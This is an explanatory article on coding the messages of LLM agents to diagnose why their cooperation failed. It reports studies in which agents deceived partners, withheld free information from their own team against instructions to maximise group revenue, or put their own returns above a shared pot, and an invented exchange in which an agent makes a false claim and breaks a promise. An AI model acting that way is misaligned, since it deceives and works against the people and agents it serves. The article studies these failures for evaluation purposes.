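# Coding the messages of AI agents to find out why their cooperation failed

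## Causes of failure and what messages can say about them

In the social sciences, coding means assigning pieces of text to defined categories by written rules, so that researchers can count and compare them. Experimental economists code the messages that people send each other before a joint decision. More recently, researchers have applied the method to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and writes to other agents in ordinary language. When several agents talk but fail to reach an available outcome, an evaluator can sort their messages into proposals, promises, threats, concessions and false statements, and use the result to judge why they failed.

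The cause of a failure is rarely obvious from the transcript alone. For example, two agents may agree on a plan that then fails because one of them does something else. That agent may have wanted something different all along, expected its partner to back out first, or tried to do its part and failed.

### The three causes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agents' objectives. It defines miscoordination as the failure of agents with a mutual and clear objective to align their behaviour to achieve it. As an illustration, Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to do so by moving left, which they give as the Indian convention. On the same road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training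 failed in 2 of 40. Neither model had any reason to block the vehicle. On a strict reading, the term covers only agents with identical preferences, but Hammond and colleagues also allow it where interests largely overlap. The looser sense is more useful for diagnosis. In that sense, miscoordination is failure among agents who would all have preferred the same available outcome but whose beliefs or actions did not match.

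Conflict is failure caused by at least one agent pursuing an aim at odds with the others' aims. Hammond and colleagues use the word slightly differently, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one agent without being worse for the others. Their definition describes the result, so an evaluator who wants to know how the agents reached it needs one based on the agents' aims.

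The remaining cause is competence failure, in which an agent was willing to do something but unable to do it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish incompetence from both miscoordination and conflict because it does not result from agents competently pursuing their objectives.

The cause matters because a fix for one kind of failure may not help with another. For miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues recommend better communication, shared conventions and agents that can predict one another. Their recommendations for conflict include payments between agents, credible commitments and institutions that govern what agents may do. An incompetent agent presumably needs clearer instructions or better tools.

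Some evidence suggests that knowing why cooperation failed helps in choosing a remedy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 in groups of ten identical agents, each holding information that the others needed. Agents lost nothing by passing it on, and all were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17% of the best possible output. When software answered all requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and the o3 agents decided whether to reply, output was only 15%. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14% even when software answered every request, so it had a different problem. A small bonus for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output but raised GPT-4.1-mini's by only a fifth.

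The diagnosis did not always predict which remedy would help most, though. GPT-5-mini had similar test results to o3, yet it gained more from a spelled-out procedure (99%) than from the bonus (75%). GPT-4.1-mini gained most when the researchers hid the other agents' earnings, which one would not expect to be the best remedy for incompetence.

A remedy can also make outcomes worse. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on high-stakes versions of several classic games, including Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. Non-binding messages before play improved results on average, but in Chicken they raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight.

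### One transcript, two payoff tables

Suppose agents A and B can each work jointly on a task or work alone. Each writes to the other, "I will work jointly." A does so, but B works alone. Whether B's move makes sense depends on the payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each agent. A's payoff comes first in every cell.

Table 1

| | B works jointly | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
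| A works jointly | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A works alone | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Table 2

| | B works jointly | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| A works jointly | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A works alone | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that A will keep its word. In table 1, joint work brings B 4 if A keeps its word and 0 if A does not, so 4*p* on average. Working alone brings an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Joint work is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. If B puts the chance at 60%, it will work alone, even though it prefers the joint outcome to every other. The likely cause of the failure is miscoordination, because B misjudged A.

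Table 2 changes one number. An agent that works alone beside a joint partner now gets 5 instead of 3. Working alone therefore brings B 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This beats 4*p* at every value of *p*, since the difference, 2 − *p*, never falls below 1. Even if B is certain of A, it gains by breaking its word, and conflict becomes the likelier cause. Yet the transcript is the same to the letter, and so are the actions. (By the definition of Hammond and colleagues, B's 5 against A's 0 would not even count as conflict, because every other outcome is worse for B.)

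Game theorists call the game in table 1 a stag hunt and the one in table 2 a prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models against copies of themselves. Across those models, the agents reached the best joint outcome in only 57% of stag hunts and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas.

The two promises are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff. They can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that listeners act on what they hear, so a speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's will not want to mislead. In their example, a job applicant alone knows how able she is. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high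 ability.

In both tables, B does better when A works jointly, whatever B itself does, so B has a reason to send the promise even if it means to work alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that an agreement of this kind conveys no information about what the players will do, even in a stag hunt like table 1. The counterargument is that the promise in table 1 is self-committing, Farrell and Rabin's term for a promise that the sender does best to keep if the receiver believes it. In table 2, B does best to break the promise if A believes it.

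Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument on people, mostly students in Barcelona. One player in each pair announced a move in writing before both chose. In a stag hunt with the same 2/3 threshold as table 1, senders kept 107 of 112 announcements that they would cooperate. They kept 94% of such announcements across all three of his stag hunts, but 7 of 71 in a prisoner's dilemma.

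Agreements to cooperate do not always hold in stag hunts, so this separation is less clean than it looks. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players send messages and found that agreements were fragile when players wanted their partner to cooperate whatever they planned to do themselves. According to Charness, players who had agreed to cooperate did so only 50% of the time in that game, compared with 96% in a similar game where a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other.

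LLM agents fit the theory even less well. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play ten-round games with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, in the prisoner's dilemma as well as the stag hunt. Repetition may explain part of this, since an agent that expects further rounds has some reason to cooperate now. But it cannot explain why agents running the model Qwen without messages often chose the worse action in a game where one action is better whatever the partner does. In 591 of 600 pairs, both agents kept alternating between the two actions.

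So an evaluator can't determine the cause from the payoff table alone. The agents may not be choosing best responses, or they may care about something the table leaves out. For instance, if B mainly wants to beat A, it will work alone in table 1 too, because it then finishes three points ahead instead of level. This seems to be a practical concern, given the o3 agents that withheld free information from their own team.

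### How much one coded message counts

A coded message helps identify the cause of a failure to the extent that it is more probable under one cause than under another. The ratio of the two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, measures the message's diagnostic value. In a hypothetical case where agents break promises in 60% of failures caused by conflict and 30% of those caused by miscoordination, the ratio for a broken promise is 2. An evaluator who started with even odds between the two causes and then found a broken promise should move to odds of 2 to 1 in favour of conflict, which leaves a one in three chance that the agents merely failed to coordinate.

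The general rule is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio, so the starting odds matter. If miscoordination had been four times as common as conflict, the same broken promise would still leave miscoordination ahead by 2 to 1. Finding no broken promise is evidence against conflict. This happens in 40% of conflict cases and 70% of miscoordination cases, so it moves the odds of conflict from even to 4 to 7. A second broken promise does not necessarily double the odds again, because an agent that broke one promise out of mistrust will probably break the next for the same reason, and the evaluator then learns little from it.

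An evaluator trying to explain a failure can easily compute the wrong ratio by comparing how often senders break promises overall, instead of how often they had broken them in the cases that failed. In Charness's data, senders broke 6% of their cooperative promises in the stag hunts and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, which is 15 times as often. Among pairs that failed to reach joint cooperation after a cooperative promise, the sender had broken the promise in 19 of 33 stag-hunt pairs (58%) and 64 of 70 prisoner's dilemma pairs (91%), which is only about 1.6 times as often. The ratio drops because a broken promise is unsurprising under either cause once a plan has failed. The stag-hunt figure rests on only 33 failures among people, so the 1.6 is not a reliable estimate for LLM agents.

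A frequent code is useless as evidence if it appears equally often in the cases it is meant to distinguish. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares failed and successful debates among LLM agents working on the same question. Persistent wrong framing, where a group sticks to a mistaken reading of the problem, appeared in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, a ratio of 7.5. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each, a ratio of 1, but someone who read only the failed debates might well have blamed them. These ratios compare failures with successes, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing one cause of failure with another.

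### The steps of a coding study

A coding study is one way to get figures like the 60% and the 30%. The researchers first write a codebook of definitions, examples and rules for the coders to follow. They also choose the unit of coding, which is the stretch of text that receives a code (one message, one turn or a whole conversation). This choice affects the count. The exchange between A and B contains two promises if the unit is the message, and perhaps a single agreement if it is the conversation.

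Human or automated coders then code the transcripts. At least two code the same material so that the researchers can check how far they agree beyond chance. Finally, the researchers link the codes to the outcomes. To say anything about causes, they also need evidence of the cause from outside the messages, such as an experiment that varies the payoffs.

Coders who know how an interaction ended may let that influence how they interpret its messages. Pitre and colleagues guarded against this with outcome-blind coding. They had an LLM label 500 debates that had ended in the right answer, but withheld the outcome from it. The LLM found at least one error in 91% of the debates.

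The codebook also needs categories that bear on the question. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in LLM agents, describes a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) that sorted failures in seven multi-agent systems into fourteen types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking or ending the task. The scheme suits an engineer who wants to know which part of the process to repair, but it was not built to distinguish conflicting aims from mismatched beliefs. Its "misalignment between agents" heading covers lost information and conflicting assumptions, and B's broken promise could fall under it with either payoff table.

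### When a failure has several causes

Failures often have more than one cause, so Pitre and colleagues allowed several labels for each failed debate. Failure to recover from an error appeared in 95% of their failed debates and a faulty group decision in 83%, so at least 78% had both. *CollabSim* (2026), a set of controlled experiments on collaboration among LLM agents, found different failures in different tasks. In a trading task with a shared goal, one agent stopped trading and made everything it needed itself, and the group split into separate producers. In an investment task, agents favored their own guaranteed return over the group's pot.

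The fault may also lie in the channel. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examines faults in the messages that LLM agents exchange, including messages that lose part of their content without warning to the recipient. Suppose A's promise in table 1 never reaches B in full. B's estimate drops below 2/3, so B works alone. The agents miscoordinate, though both were willing and able to cooperate.

Causes can also contribute to each other. B may face the payoffs of table 1 but suspect that A faces those of table 2, and work alone to protect itself. Their aims do not conflict, but B believes they do, and its messages may look just as guarded as if it were right. Where causes can mix in this way, estimating the odds of "conflict against miscoordination" is misleading, because both may be present. It is safer to estimate separately the odds that each cause is present, and to let a single failure score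 high on more than one.

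## What counts as a proposal, promise, threat, concession or false statement

Before an evaluator can count broken promises, someone has to decide which messages are promises, and people's wording is often ambiguous. In a trust experiment reported in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), one participant wrote "I'm going to roll" and another wrote "I think I shall choose roll." Charness and Dufwenberg coded the first message as a promise and the second as empty talk.

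In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, the receiver of the message chooses between Out, which pays both players $5 ($7 in some sessions), and In, which lets the sender decide whether to roll a die. A sender who rolls gets $10, and the receiver gets $12 unless the die shows a 1. A sender who does not roll gets $14, and the receiver gets nothing. A selfish sender therefore does best to promise a roll and then not roll. Their *Supplement to "Promises and Partnership"* (2006) prints every message next to its code and the sender's choice. Of the 91 people who could write to a receiver, 48 promised to roll, and 10 of those 48 chose not to.

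### Promises, predictions and proposals

Definitions of a promise usually start from speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking. J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. He also held that an insincere promise is still a promise. A coder who follows him can record that an agent made a promise without knowing whether it meant to keep it.

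John Searle set out the conditions for a promise in more detail in *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker talks about their own future action. The hearer would prefer that the speaker do it, and the speaker believes this. It is not obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker intends to do it, or at least accepts responsibility for intending to, and takes on an obligation by speaking.

A coder can tell from the text whose action the message is about, and can usually tell from the payoffs whether the receiver would welcome it, but cannot see the sender's intentions. The definition should not depend on whether the agent would have done the same thing without promising, because that is close to what the evaluator is trying to find out. A workable rule is to count a message as a promise if the sender commits itself to a future action of its own that the receiver would welcome. With this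 rule, the coder also doesn't need to decide whether a language model can have intentions or obligations.

A prediction may concern the same action as a promise, but it does not commit the speaker to that action. If an agent writes "I'll probably work jointly" and then works alone, its forecast was wrong, but it has not broken a promise. Hedges such as "probably" and "I think" are the usual sign of a prediction, though coders may not treat them consistently. Charness and Dufwenberg coded one message as a promise in which the sender asked about the odds of rolling a 1 and added "I'll try my best," presumably because the message implies that the sender will roll. But "Hopefully I'll make a lucky role," from a sender who then did not roll, implies the same thing, and they coded it as empty talk.

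A proposal suggests an action or a joint plan for the other agent to accept or reject. It may include the sender's own part without committing the sender to it. One participant wrote that "you should choose 'in' and I should choose 'roll'", which was coded as empty talk. Another argued for the same plan but ended with "So I'm a roller if you're in", which was coded as a promise. The first sender rolled and the second did not.

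A conditional offer, such as "If you choose in I'll roll", commits the sender only if the other side does its part, so the codebook needs a rule for when the condition fails. In the trust game, 10 of the 48 promises went to receivers who chose Out. Leaving out these pairs changes the count of broken promises from 10 of 48 to 8 of 38. Charness and Dufwenberg had good reason to include them, because senders chose without knowing the receiver's choice and were told to presume it was In. An evaluator of AI agents often can't be sure that the sender chose under those conditions.

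The rule on wording has a larger effect on the number of broken promises. Only 11 of the 48 promises contain an explicit pledge ("promise", "swear", "guarantee" or "my word"). A coder who required one would report 2 broken promises instead of 10, although the share broken would hardly change (18% instead of 21%). The researchers classed "I will make a decision where we both get money" and "CHOOSE IN, SO WE CAN ROLL" as empty talk, and neither sender rolled. Counting those two messages and the one about a lucky roll as promises would raise the number broken to 13.

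A commitment break is any action that differs from the one the agent announced, so it is not always a broken promise. One sender, who seems to have thought the game had several rounds, announced a plan not to roll in the first round but to roll afterwards. The sender then rolled in the first round, which counts as a commitment break even though the receiver had little reason to complain.

Agents can also promise things they cannot deliver. In sessions where the other player wrote the message, one sender offered to pay the partner $4 if the partner rolled and the die did not show a 1. Players never learned who their partners were, so the sender probably had no way to pay. The message still meets the definition of a promise. A coder should record separately whether the sender could keep the promise, because breaking one that the sender could not keep may be a competence failure.

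### Threats and warnings

Searle defined a promise as a pledge to do something for the hearer, and a threat as a pledge to do something to the hearer. A message can therefore be a threat even if it contains the word "promise", as in "If you work alone, I promise I'll delete your files."

The economist Thomas Schelling added a condition about incentives in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who makes a threat tries to influence the other side's choice by saying they will do something they would prefer not to do when the time comes. If they would do it anyway out of self-interest, they are only giving a warning. In everyday use, "warning" also covers harm the speaker does not control, as in "the server shuts down at noon."

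Schelling's condition is hard to apply to real messages. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2009), pairs of people set a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. In the first period, each player could gain by undercutting the other. In the second, each did best to match the other's price, and both earned most at the high price. A player could therefore use the low price in the second period to punish cheating in the first. One participant threatened to do this "no matter what." The partner objected, "you are giving up money just to spite someone you will never know".

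If the cheater would have set a high price in the second period, choosing low would have cost the punisher money, so the message was a threat by Schelling's test and the partner was right. But if both players expected low prices after cheating, choosing low was the punisher's best response, and the message was a warning. To tell which it was, the coder would have to know what the players expected.

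Threats are easier to code in two steps. First, the coder asks who would cause the harm. If the sender would cause it, depending on what the receiver does, the message is a threat. If the harm would happen without the sender, the message is a warning. Second, where the payoffs and expectations are known well enough, the evaluator can record whether the sender would have wanted to carry out the threat.

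Cooper and Kühn also separated explicit threats, which specified the punishment (usually a low price in the second period), from implicit ones, such as a player's warning that "all bets are off" if the other cheated. The difference matters for theory because a partner who does not know the punishment cannot tell whether cheating would be profitable.

Coders also have less behaviour to check for threats than for promises, because the sender has nothing to carry out if the receiver gives in. A coder can identify an unfulfilled threat only when the receiver defies it and the sender does not carry it out.

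### Concessions

A concession is an offer worth less to the sender than the sender's previous offer on the same matter, so a coder must compare the two offers to identify one. Suppose two agents are dividing $30. If one asks for $20 and then for $17, it has conceded $3. If it next writes "I am being very flexible, so let's say 17", it has only restated its offer. If it had opened with "I could ask for 25, but I'll settle for 20", that would not have been a concession, because it had never asked for $25.

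When a negotiation covers several issues, a coder also needs to know how much each one matters to the sender. For example, an agent might offer to give up two hours of server time, each worth one point to it, in return for an earlier deadline worth three points. The agent gives up something on one issue, but the new package is worth one point more to it than the old one. A codebook should include a rule for whether this counts as a concession on server time or as no concession at all.

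Negotiation researchers disagree about how to code an offer on a single issue. *Talking it through* (Adair and Loewenstein, 2013), a review of work on communication in negotiation, reports that most coding schemes divide tactics into integrative ones, which help both sides find a good solution, and distributive ones, which claim value for the speaker. Researchers generally count a single-issue offer as distributive, but some count it as integrative because a series of such offers can lead both sides to a good solution by trial and error. The code can therefore depend on whether the coder looks at the offer alone or as part of the series.

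### False statements, errors and lies

A false statement is a claim about a checkable fact that was untrue when the agent made it. To identify one, the coder needs a record of the facts as well as the transcript. Calling the statement a lie also requires evidence that the agent believed it was false. The coder can rarely tell from a transcript whether the agent was lying or sincerely mistaken, so the safest first code is "false".

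In one message from the trust game, a single claim was wrong in two ways. The sender urged the receiver to choose In and wrote "You have a 5/7 chance of making more money!" The correct figure was 5/6 if the sender rolled and zero if not. The arithmetic looks like a sincere error, since someone trying to lure the receiver in had no reason to understate the odds. The claim also implied that the sender would roll, and the sender did not. That was more damaging than the arithmetic, and the message doesn't show whether the sender already knew it was untrue.

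Announcements about the future need separate treatment. When agent B writes "I will work jointly" and then works alone, its action is a commitment break. An evaluator would have to show that B already intended to work alone when it wrote the message to call the message itself false. The agent's reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before it acts and which other agents do not see, might provide evidence of this.

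A promise can also be worded as a claim about the past. One sender in the trust game wrote "I promise that I have chosen to ROLL" before senders had handed in their choices. Charness and Dufwenberg coded the message as a promise, which seems sensible, and the sender did roll.

The table below gives short forms of the five definitions that a coder could work from.

| Category | Apply when | Do not apply when |
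|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The sender puts forward an action or joint plan for the receiver to accept or reject | The sender only says what it expects to happen |
| Promise | The sender commits itself to a future action of its own that the receiver would welcome | The sender hedges, or only recommends a plan |
| Threat | The sender says it will harm the receiver's interests if the receiver does, or fails to do, something | The harm would come about without the sender |
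| Concession | The sender makes or accepts an offer worth less to it than its own previous offer | There is no earlier offer, or the sender repeats it |
| False statement | The sender makes a claim about a checkable fact that was untrue at the time | The claim is an opinion, a forecast or an announcement of a future action |

### What existing codebooks can detect

Researchers built these codebooks for messages between people, and each reflects the question its designers wanted to answer. Charness and Dufwenberg wanted to know whether promises make people more trustworthy, so they needed only three labels: promise, empty talk and no message. The scheme is easy to apply, but it puts the sender who announced a choice not to roll in the same category as people who wrote "Good luck". An evaluator looking for signs of conflict would probably want to separate those messages.

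*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) provides a fuller manual for the same messages. A promise "explicitly states an intention" to roll if the receiver chooses In. Empty talk includes greetings, jokes and messages in which the sender is unsure what to do. Using this manual, three research assistants found 55 promises by majority vote, and three language models found 51. The original coding found 48.

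Cooper and Kühn needed codes for more complicated statements, plans of the form "if you do this, I will do that", because the theory of collusion holds that firms can keep prices high if each expects the others to punish cheating. Their codebook has separate codes for nonspecific threats, threats to respond with a medium price, threats to respond with a low price, mutual threats, and statements that a player's choice will not depend on what the other does. It also covers proposals, agreement and disagreement, explanations, trust and past play.

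Some of their codes for the second period relate directly to why cooperation failed. Coders marked apologies for cheating, attempts to justify it, and questions about whether it had been deliberate or accidental. They also marked inaccurate reports, but only those about past play.

Two other codebooks that Baranski and colleagues reused have no category for promises. The first comes from an experiment in which a manager writes to a group whose earnings depend on its least hard-working member. The codes, eleven in all, cover the level of effort the manager suggests, explanations, remarks about trust, positive and negative feedback, and social chat. The second codebook, from a game in which three people divide $30 by majority vote, has four codes: a split among all three, a deal that leaves one person out, a plan by the two voters to reject the offer and share the money next round, and competition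 between voters. Coders mark competition when, for instance, the proposer tells one voter how little the other would accept. They do not record whether the figure is true, so the coding would not show that a proposer had made it up.

Negotiation schemes cover more types of behaviour. According to Adair and Loewenstein, the 21 subcategories of Putnam and Jones's Bargaining Process Analysis II (1982) fall under substantive, strategic, persuasive, task-related, affective and procedural communication. The scheme was meant to capture both the content and the function of bargaining. A scheme by Donohue and colleagues classifies each statement twice, as a response to what came before and as a cue for what comes next. In each role, the statement can be coded as attacking, defending or integrating.

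*NegotiAct* (Hüffmeier, 2024) is probably the most comprehensive of these schemes. It draws on 89 earlier coding schemes and has 47 mutually exclusive codes, under headings that include offers and socio-emotional statements. Researchers can split a code into finer ones and still trace these back to the original, which keeps results comparable across studies. Its size suits research on how a negotiation unfolds. An evaluator diagnosing failed cooperation may never need most of the codes, and might have to split others to separate, for example, conditional promises from unconditional ones.

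| Codebook | Main categories | Built to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg | Promise, empty talk, no message | Whether the sender committed to cooperating |
| Cooper and Kühn | Proposals, responses, threats, explanations, trust, past play | Plans that depend on what the other player does |
| Manager's messages (in Baranski and colleagues) | Suggested effort, explanation, trust, feedback, social chat | How a leader gets a group to coordinate |
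| Three-person bargaining (in Baranski and colleagues) | Three-way split, two-person deal, future coalition, competition | Who joins with whom, and on what terms |
| Bargaining Process Analysis II | Substantive, strategic, persuasive, task-related, affective, procedural | Content and function of bargaining |
| NegotiAct | 47 codes, including several behaviours that earlier schemes left out | Patterns over the course of a negotiation |

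### Choices that affect the count

Researchers have no common standard for the unit of coding. Baranski and colleagues found 114 articles in major economics journals from 2000 to 2025 in which participants wrote free-form messages, and 96 of these quantified the content. Counts of promises are not comparable between studies that use different units, even if the studies define a promise the same way.

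Smaller coding units separate acts that a single message combines. Adair and Loewenstein give the example of a negotiator who answers a threat with "Don't threaten me, I have plenty of other options". One scheme would split this at the comma into a rejection and a new threat, since the second half hints at walking away. Another would code the reply and the threat before it as one exchange of threats. LLM agents often propose, explain and promise in one long message, so for them the message may be too large a unit.

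The alternative to splitting is to allow several codes per unit. Cooper and Kühn let their coders tick as many categories as they saw fit. Mutually exclusive codes make it easier to study which behaviour follows which, but they require either small units or a rule for which code to record when, for example, a message contains both a promise and a threat.

Coders also have to choose whether to judge a message by its words alone or by its function in context. Some messages make no sense without that context. Managers in the effort experiment wrote messages such as "do the same as before", and people dividing $30 wrote "10/15/5" for a three-way split. Language models misread such shorthand until Baranski and colleagues explained it in the instructions.

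But context can also bias the codes toward the conclusion they are meant to test. If a coder calls a vague message a threat because the payoffs gave the sender a reason to threaten, the evaluator cannot then use that threat as evidence of what the sender wanted. Cooper and Kühn repeatedly told their coders to record what people had said, not why they had said it or what effect it had. They asked coders to flag cheating only to help find interesting conversations, and used the prices players chose to measure cheating in the analysis. This separation seems worth copying. Coders can use earlier messages to work out what a sentence refers to, and leave payoffs and outcomes to a later step.

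Researchers can fix their categories beforehand or draw them from the data. Charness and Dufwenberg chose theirs beforehand because they were studying promises. Cooper and Kühn first read a sample of messages and created a code for anything that might affect play. They later gave up some distinctions. For example, they merged weak and clear agreement because they found no valid way to separate them. Reading a sample first is probably wise with LLM agents, which may phrase commitments in ways that codebooks written for students did not anticipate. Researchers who do this need to test the finished codebook on messages they didn't use to write it.

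Researchers can also classify messages in a way that relies less on their own definitions. In *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game*, Houser and Xiao (2010) rewarded people for classifying messages the same way as one another. The resulting label reflects how readers expect other readers to take a message. This suits promises quite well, since the receiver cares whether the wording gave grounds to rely on the sender. It suits concessions and false statements less well, because a popular reading of them can be wrong.

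### One exchange, line by line

Suppose agents A and B face the stag-hunt payoffs in table 1, where each does best by working jointly if the other does too. They also have to divide ten hours on a shared server. In the invented exchange below, each message has several codes.

| No. | Sender | Message | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "We should both go joint." | Proposal |
| 2 | B | "Fine. I need seven of the hours, because my part takes seven to run." | Acceptance; offer; factual claim |
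| 3 | A | "I can give you five." | Counter-offer |
| 4 | B | "Seven, as I said." | Restated offer |
| 5 | A | "All right, six." | Concession of one hour |
| 6 | B | "Six will do. I'll do my part if you do yours." | Acceptance; concession of one hour; conditional promise |
| 7 | A | "I will work jointly." | Promise |
| 8 | B | "If the server is slow, though, I may end up working alone." | Prediction |
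| 9 | A | "You'll regret that." | Implicit threat or warning |
| 10 | B | "Don't worry, I expect to be on the joint task by noon." | Prediction |

The server's log shows that B's part takes five hours to run, so the claim in message 2 is false. B may have lied to get more time or made a bad estimate. In message 6, B came down from seven hours to six, but it needed only five, so the hour it gave up may have been worth nothing to B. A coder who measures concessions in hours will count two equal concessions, while one who measures them by their value to the agents may count only A's.

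Message 1 is a proposal by the definition above. Under the manager's codebook, it would be a suggested level of effort. In the trust game, it would probably count as empty talk, like the message about what each player "should" choose. On a looser reading, the proposal also implies a promise, because A could not sincerely recommend that both work jointly unless it meant to do so itself. B's "Fine" would then imply a promise too.

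If agent B tells agent A "I'll do my part if you do yours", B has made a conditional promise. The agents choose at the same time, so B cannot know whether the condition holds. The simplest rule is to judge the promise by what A does. If A works jointly and B does not, B has broken its promise, even if it expected A to back out. If A works alone, the promise no longer binds B.

"You'll regret that" does not specify who would cause the regret. With the payoffs in table 1, if its partner chooses joint work, B gets 3 by working alone and 4 by joining in. B would therefore regret working alone even if A did nothing, so the message is plausibly a warning. In the prisoner's dilemma of table 2, B would get 5 by working alone instead of 4, and the message makes more sense as a threat of later punishment or an appeal to B's conscience. If a coder uses the payoffs to decide, the label depends on them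 as well as on the message. It is better to record "implicit threat or warning" and note that A named no punishment.

Now suppose the server runs at normal speed, A works jointly and B works alone. The table shows how many promises B broke under three rules, along with the total number of broken promises if both agents had worked alone.

| What counts as a promise | Promises (message numbers) | Broken if only B works alone | Broken if both work alone |
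|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, unconditional commitments | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Also conditional promises, if the condition is met | 6, 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Also accepted proposals and predictions of one's own cooperation | 1, 2, 6, 7, 10 | 3 | 4 |

B's single decision to work alone therefore counts as zero, one or three broken promises, depending on the rule. The three under the loosest rule are not independent evidence, since they all come from the same choice. If the unit is the conversation, coders record one failed agreement, whether one agent or both worked alone.

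For each statement, coders can record separately who is to act, what they are to do, on what condition, and whether the wording is explicit, implied or hedged. They then don't have to commit too early to one rule for what counts as a promise. The evaluator can count the broken promises under each rule and check whether the diagnosis changes.

Whether a failure is attributed to conflict or miscoordination may well depend on the coding rule. With the hypothetical rates used earlier, an evaluator who starts with even odds would favour conflict under the middle rule, but miscoordination under the strictest rule, which finds no broken promise by B. But those rates would also change with the rule, so an evaluator can only use rates from a study that coded promises the same way.

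## How far human and automated coders agree

Two people can apply the same codebook to the same message and still code it differently. *Using machine learning for communication classification* (Penczynski, 2019) describes how experimental economists usually deal with this. Two research assistants code every message separately, then learn where they disagreed and get a chance to reconcile. The researchers analyse only the codes on which both agree. This makes the data cleaner, but it tends to remove the most ambiguous messages. Agreement after discussion may also just mean that one assistant persuaded the other, so the level of agreement before discussion is more useful.

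### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of messages that two coders treat the same way. It flatters the coders when a code is very common or very rare. If each of them applied a code to 90% of messages at random, they would still agree on 82%, because both would apply it to 81% and neither to 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *O* is the observed share of agreement and *E* is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the code. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often than that. By convention, researchers call 0.6 or more "substantial" agreement and 0.8 or more "near perfect".

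The invented figures below show how two coders might handle promises and threats in 100 messages.

| | Promises | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply the code | 40 | 1 |
| Only coder 1 applies it | 10 | 2 |
| Only coder 2 applies it | 10 | 2 |
| Neither applies it | 40 | 95 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 94.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.32 |
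| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Each coder labels half of the 100 messages as promises, so by chance they would both say "promise" 25% of the time and both say "no promise" another 25%. They actually agree on 80%, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For threats, they agree on 96% of the messages, but kappa is lower. Each coder finds only three threats, so chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.31.

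Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the codes were shuffled among the messages. It works with any number of coders and with missing codes, but it treats rare codes much as kappa does. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which becomes small when nearly all messages fall into one category, so AC1 stays high for rare codes such as threats.

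Researchers call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox, and sometimes dismiss the low kappa for that reason. Whether they should depends on how they will use the codes. In the invented example, the coders agreed on only one of the five messages in which at least one of them saw a threat. An evaluator who plans to use the threats as evidence should therefore trust the kappa of 0.31 more than the 96% agreement.

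For the manager experiment, Baranski and colleagues compared codes from research assistants and language models. In one rare category, kappa was 0.257 and AC1 was 0.896, a gap they put down to the paradox. Their figures imply that the models and the assistants both applied the code to 7 messages, the models alone to another 26, and the assistants alone to another 7. This seems to be a real disagreement, since the models used the code more than twice as often as the assistants did, yet applied it to only half of the messages the assistants had coded that way.

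### Truth and shared convention

High agreement shows that coders interpret messages in the same way. This may be because the messages are clear, or because the coders have picked up the same habits from the codebook.

In Houser and Xiao's coordination game, participants earn money when their answer matches the most common one, so their explicit goal is a shared reading. This resembles the ESP game, in which people labelled tens of millions of internet images by trying to match one another.

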